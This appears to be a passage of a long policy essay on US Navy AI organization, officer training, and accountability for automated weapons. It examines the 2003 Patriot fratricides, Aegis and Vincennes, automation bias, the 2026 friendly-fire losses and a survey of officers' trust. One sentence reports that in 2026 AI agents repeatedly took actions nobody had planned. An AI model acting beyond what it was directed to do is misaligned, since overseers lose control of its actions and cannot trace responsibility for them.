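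### What happened to the Pentagon's AI office

The office that was supposed to lend the Navy authority has changed its name twice and its place in the Pentagon more than once.

| Date | Name | Reports to |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Joint Artificial Intelligence Center | Chief Information Officer |
| December 2021 | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office | Deputy Secretary of Defense |
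| August 2025 | Same name | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
| November 2026 | Super Intelligence Office | No change announced |

The 2021 change brought the office closer to the authority Work wanted. The Congressional Research Service calls the 2025 move "an effective demotion", and Shanahan said it signaled to the force that AI wasn't a priority. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting deputy, defended the move in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), saying it let the office work much more quickly.

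Events since then have given Shanahan's prediction little support. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that use of the office's Maven Smart System, and spending on it, surged in 2026. In *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Pentagon's new approach treats AI like electricity, which many systems need, and moves away from relying on a central office. That is close to Shanahan's own view of AI.

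Accountability looks worse, as the military can evidently spread AI widely without making it clear who answers for it. The November renaming followed a presidential order to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the new term covers the same systems, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Afterwards the office's website listed only two leaders, and Pentagon spokespeople wouldn't tell Vincent who was running Maven. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that Congress's auditors had found that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

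### What the Navy built

The Navy appointed a chief AI officer in December 2019: Brett Vaughan, a civilian who kept his existing job managing AI research. His official duties were to shape and inform the Navy's plans and policies. In *US Navy* (2022), a magazine-style report on the service's AI work, he described himself as "part ambassador". He had helped to set up AI task forces in each branch of naval warfare, which addressed the split between communities. But most of the Navy's more than 1,000 AI activities were still in research and development, four years after McLemore and Jimenez had complained about this problem.

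By 2026 several senior people shared the job. The chief data and AI officer for the Navy and Marine Corps, a post Ciro Lopez held on an acting basis, led work on that July's AI strategy and must maintain a plan for carrying it out. In August, Barry Tanner became the permanent chief information officer, with AI adoption as a main concern. He is the principal adviser to the civilian Secretary of the Navy and oversees more than $12 billion of information technology, according to the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Appoints M. Barry Tanner* (2026).

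The strategy also calls for an AI War Council by the end of December 2026. The council is meant to choose priorities, align resources and approve in advance changes to data-sharing and AI rules that the Navy might need in wartime. If it has real influence over budgets, it could deal with two of the barriers from 2018, competition for money and divisions between communities. But it would be a committee, and McLemore and Jimenez wanted one officer who could say "I am accountable for operationalizing Naval AI". None of the posts above quite fits that description.

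The Navy has moved away from Rickover's approach to risk. Naval Reactors set strict technical standards centrally, while the new strategy would "push risk determinations to the lowest level", according to the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026). This may well suit software that crews need to change quickly, but it also spreads responsibility among many more people, who will need to understand well what they are approving.

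### Careers and schooling

For years the Navy's career system discouraged officers from acquiring that understanding. Schramm and Kline reported that far fewer officers eligible for command at sea were studying operations analysis, McLemore's field, at the Naval Postgraduate School. The last naval aviator to graduate in that specialty did so in 2014. Officers regarded time away for advanced study as "dead time" at best, and sometimes as a "career killer". In an article for the Mendoza College of Business, Kline, Schramm and Scott Nestler wrote that a career programme the Navy started for operations analysts in 2011 had effectively ended by 2019. They wanted promotion paths that would let these specialists reach the rank of admiral.

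In 2024 the Navy gave enlisted sailors a clearer route into robotics by creating a specialty, robotics warfare specialist, which Vaughan had said in 2022 was in development. The 2026 strategy aims to double the number of qualified data scientists and engineers, including those in AI, by September 2029. Both steps follow the essay's advice to train people within the service, although the Navy's announcement of the strategy doesn't mention special pay.

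Losing people to industry may also hurt the Navy less than McLemore and Jimenez feared. Vaughan guessed that nine out of ten junior officers he might meet who could program AI would be reservists with civilian jobs at companies such as Google or Amazon. The Navy can still use their skills, though not every day.

Teaching operators to question a system is a separate task from hiring engineers to build it, and public signs of progress on that teaching are modest. Koenig (2026), in *U.S. Naval War College students and faculty discuss uses*, describes two days of AI lectures and workshops that July for incoming students and faculty. Schramm and Kline thought the Navy could manage without a dedicated AI school like the ones it had set up for nuclear power and Aegis, because existing institutions already taught the mathematics and programming. That is reasonable for analysts, but the sailors who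 would have to decide whether to switch off a weapon need long practice on the system itself, including practice with its failures, which a short series of lectures can't provide.

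## Trust, speed and accountability: the September 2019 essay with Charles Clark

In September 2019 McLemore and Charles Clark published *The Devil You Know*, an essay about who should answer for an automated weapon that kills the wrong people. They wrote it after the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, asked how to ensure that the public, commanders and users could trust military AI. They argue that the public will keep trusting the military with such weapons only if particular people are accountable for what the weapons do.

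### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Clark and McLemore begin with Patriot, the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet over northern Kuwait, killing its pilot and navigator. About ten days later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Between these two incidents, a Patriot battery targeted an American F-16, and the F-16's pilot disabled its radar with a missile.

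Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the campaign. Nine successfully engaged ballistic missiles and two (18%) were fratricides. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of why Patriot crews made these mistakes.

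Clark and McLemore write that the batteries were in a mode that let missiles fire without anyone acting. That seems to be true of only some of the incidents. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, report that in others Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person approved firing at a target the system had misidentified. That target was probably the Tornado, because the battery that shot down the F/A-18 was in automatic mode.

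Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that even the F/A-18's loss involved a human order. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found White's aircraft.

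Clark and McLemore also write that a switch to manual control ended the fratricides. No more occurred, but Patriot units never fired again in that campaign, so their record can't show whether manual control made them safer. The Air Force, which controlled them, had withdrawn their authority to shoot, even in self-defence, without its specific permission, which would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Clark and McLemore concede that the change might have been impossible against a stronger enemy. Hawley goes further, saying that it effectively took Patriot out of the fight and that, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot.

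### Restrained and unrestrained AI

Clark and McLemore wanted new terms for handing tasks back and forth between people and machines. They used "restrained AI" for a system that people have deliberately slowed so that they can understand its actions, and "unrestrained AI" for one that may act too fast for people to understand.

McLemore and Clark give the example of a commander in charge of an aircraft carrier and its escorts. In a crisis, the commander removes the restraints on the group's point defences, the short-range weapons that protect ships from incoming missiles. The ships can then react faster but are more likely to hit friendly forces. When tension falls, the commander restrains the weapons again.

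The F/A-18's loss is good evidence of the need for clearer words, although Clark and McLemore don't use it that way. The tactical director meant his order as "prepare", but it had the effect of "fire". An order to unrestrain the battery would have been harder to misunderstand.

Slowing a system can put a military at a disadvantage because an opponent may not slow theirs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ship detects incoming missiles 100 seconds before they arrive and its crew needs ten seconds to check each one before firing. The crew can check at most ten. If twenty arrive, the ship must either fire at the other ten unchecked or not fire at them at all.

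This can happen even if the incoming missiles contain no AI, and the problem is older than the essay suggests. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where people had no time to decide and the risk of hitting something friendly was much lower. Hawley has grown less optimistic about automation over his career, but he still thinks defending against a mass missile attack requires it.

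McLemore returned to the dilemma a month after the essay, at the Naval War College conference. Steele (2019) reported in *U.S. Naval War College Conference on Artificial Intelligence* that he expected the United States would have to automate weapons or navigation to compete in complicated scenarios. He thought a person who understood the system would probably have to stay "in the loop" for accountability. But he suggested that commanders might want unrestrained AI when things were "going south" and people had lost track of the situation.

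These remarks are hard to reconcile. Nobody can approve each shot from a system that fires faster than anyone can follow, so a person can at most be accountable for deciding to unrestrain it, including where and for how long. A commander who has lost track of the situation may not know whether an airliner is nearby, and so is in a poor position to make that decision.

### Patriot and Aegis

Clark and McLemore wrote that no such language existed, but Patriot and the Navy's ship-based air defence system, Aegis, already had named levels of automation. Kahn and colleagues compared the two systems' levels.

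| Who does what | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies the contact | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The computer identifies it | Automatic identification mode | Identification doctrines |
| The computer picks out threats and a person fires | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine |
| The computer fires unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine |

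In Aegis, a doctrine is a set of rules that the crew can switch on. For example, the crew can automate radio requests for aircraft in a chosen area to identify themselves, while leaving everything else manual.

These terms are more exact than Clark and McLemore's about who does what, but they don't indicate whether anyone has time to understand what the system is doing. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, according to a British inquiry cited in *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024). A crew in that position may approve whatever is on the screen, whichever mode the system is in. The word "unrestrained" describes this gap in the terms fairly well.

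Still, a vocabulary with only two settings could also cause trouble. Hawley thinks the main problem with Patriot's automatic mode was that it was mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement. A carrier group's commander would probably want to automate the defence against missiles coming from one direction while keeping manual control over contacts that might be airliners, but the order "Unrestrain the point defences" is too general to convey that.

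The Army and the Navy also used their similar systems very differently. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it advised crews to stay out of automatic mode. Then Patriot appeared to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. By 2002, automatic engagement was the official default, and crews learned to react quickly and trust the system without question. This led to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, sometimes despite contrary evidence.

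The Navy leaned towards human judgement. Several sailors would work to identify a contact, and they could do this by hand even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the identification equipment might fail.

That did not prevent a far deadlier mistake in July 1988, when USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. Clark and McLemore, both naval officers, don't discuss the case. It is awkward for them because slowing a system gives people a chance to catch the system's mistakes, and this mistake was the crew's.

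The Navy still has this problem. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both aviators ejected safely. A Navy investigation attributed the shootdown partly to a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment (Seck, 2025, *Five minutes of chaos*).

### Who should be accountable

Clark and McLemore want accountability for AI weapons to work as it does for other complex and dangerous equipment. The military would require rigorous training, define each commander's authority, and have an open procedure for investigating mistakes and holding the right people responsible. Trained operators, not the companies that sell a system, would certify what it can do and on which missions. Clark and McLemore would trust a thoroughly tested system only with narrow tasks whose rules are predictable, such as landing an unmanned aircraft on a carrier,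 a job that once took a highly trained pilot.

McLemore and Clark compare this to the way the US military handles landmines in South Korea, where it keeps them in marked and closely monitored fields. If a mine hurts the wrong person, investigators can identify who was in charge. The comparison suits unrestrained AI better than it might seem, because whoever lays a mine also makes the important decision long before anything explodes. But people can keep out of a minefield, which stays in place, whereas pilots in 2003 had to share the sky with the Patriot missile system. Ding reports that they feared flying near it because its radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often.

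Clark and McLemore also insist that blame belongs to people and never to the AI. Programmers can give a machine ethical rules, but it can't sin, suffer or tell right from wrong. This is probably the least controversial part of the essay, but deciding which people to blame is harder.

For that they offer three questions to ask after a mishap:

- Was it the appropriate AI to use?
- Did people use it correctly, in appropriate circumstances?
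- Did it do anything unexpected in those circumstances?

In the F/A-18 case, automatic mode was probably an appropriate choice against ballistic missiles, which leave people too little time to take part in every step. People did not use it correctly, because the tactical director either didn't know or forgot that a ready launcher would fire. As for unexpected actions, the battery fired as its designers intended, but at a track that wasn't real.

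These answers make the tactical director look at fault, and an Army board did recommend a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

Clark and McLemore allow for a design flaw that went undiscovered during testing. But Patriot's testers had discovered that it could misclassify what it was tracking. Its developers never fully fixed the problem, and operators' training didn't cover it, according to Hawley's 2007 study. The particular interference that produced the false track may have been harder to foresee. Even so, the list needs a fourth question about who knew of the weakness and put the system into service anyway.

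### Blaming the operator

Ding would often hold the procurement officials and contractors responsible. He traces the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns to a way of buying software in which the military writes its requirements, a company builds to them, and operators try the result near the end, when changing the basic design costs too much.

Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s, had served on ships with similar earlier systems during the Vietnam War. He pressed his managers to add a display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, but they didn't. Operators had to work out the change themselves in the middle of a battle by comparing altitude readings from different times. The Vincennes crew got something very close to this calculation wrong. The Navy's investigation report refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, the company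 that developed Aegis.

Ding doesn't claim that procurement was the only cause, and he accepts that crews made errors. But his evidence weakens the case for holding operators mainly accountable for accidents. It gives more support to another part of Clark and McLemore's scheme, in which operators help set a system's limits and safeguards. For that to work, operators would need to be involved early and have the power to refuse a system. If they can only sign a certificate at the end, they'll be taking responsibility for choices others made years before.

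Clark and McLemore also write that poorly trained and tested systems will act only on the preset decisions of their designers and operators. In 2026, AI agents repeatedly took actions that nobody had planned, so investigators may not always be able to trace an action to a preset decision.

Hawley's doubts are about training, on which much of the scheme depends. He argues that an inadequately trained crew makes a system fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode. The general who commissioned his study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley is no longer sure what adequate training for it would be, because people are very poor at monitoring a machine for hours and then taking over in seconds.

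After 2003 the Army taught crews that Patriot could be wrong and had them practise on incidents like the shootdowns. By 2017 it hadn't made the training much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became really proficient. Similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when crews met something they hadn't trained for.

Thorough testing may not solve this either. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, draws on an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Some invented numbers show how that could happen:

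| Aircraft the system misidentifies | Mistakes the crew catches | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100 | 90% | 1 in 100 |
| 2 in 100 | 20% | 1.6 in 100 |
| 0.5 in 100 | None | 0.5 in 100 |

The system in the middle row is five times as accurate as the one above it, but more of its mistakes get through because its crew has grown used to its being right. The most accurate system is the safest of the three even with nobody checking it. Greater reliability is therefore dangerous only when it makes a crew complacent and the system still isn't good enough to work alone, which Hawley calls automation's "dangerous middle ground". Patriot was in that middle ground in 2003, and its record partly supports the claim in McLemore's 2018 essay with Lauzen that too much trust is worse than too little.

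### Friendly fire in 2026

On 1 March 2026, US Eastern time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences, and many people assumed a Patriot battery was responsible. Four days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked the incident to the 2003 shootdowns and to AI weapons, but gave no evidence that automation had played a part.

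By then, other reporting had pointed to a pilot. Three people familiar with initial reports told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was the cause, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*. It may have fired three air-to-air missiles while responding to Iranian drones, according to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. Central Command had not publicly confirmed this, and no official findings seem to have appeared since. On present evidence, the incident shouldn't count as a failure of automation.

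Another American jet was lost on 4 December, when an F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz because of what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The investigation continues, and again no public evidence suggests that automation was to blame.

People evidently still shoot down their own side with little help from machines. Clark and McLemore don't compare the error rate of unrestrained AI with that of people under the same kind of attack, which a fair judgement of the AI would require. The Kuwait case also shows that practice can fall far short of the open investigations they wanted, since nine months later the public still has no official explanation of what fired the missiles.

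### What officers say they trust

Clark and McLemore had no data on how much officers trust AI, but Lushenko (2026) has since provided some in *AI, trust, and the war room*. In October 2023 he surveyed senior officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each read nine fictional scenarios in which the Army used a new AI technology in a large war against a peer opponent. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the AI's purpose, its precision, its degree of autonomy and the number of civilians killed. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which he rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

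Officers' average trust was 0.68 when people and the AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. They also trusted manually operated AI less than AI under shared control. Trust rose with precision, from 0.59 at the lowest level to 0.70 at the highest. The risk of civilian deaths mattered most, with trust falling to 0.47 in the scenarios where that risk was greatest. Officers trusted AI more when it was regulated, whether under American (0.66) or international (0.67) rules.

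These results fit Clark and McLemore's emphasis on human control and accountability. They also suggest that officers don't reject autonomy outright, since 0.59 is still above the middle of the scale. Lushenko presents the experiment as a study of strategic decisions, but much of what he varied, such as strikes and precision, seems closer to the battlefield weapons in the essay.

He had expected officers to trust AI more if American adversaries were using it too, but they didn't. This is only weak evidence against the worry that an opponent's unrestrained AI will push the United States to remove the restraints on its own. The officers were rating their trust without the fear or fatigue of a real crisis, and the scenarios didn't ask them to choose between a fast system and a slow one. A commander who distrusts an unrestrained system might still switch it on if the ship would otherwise be lost.
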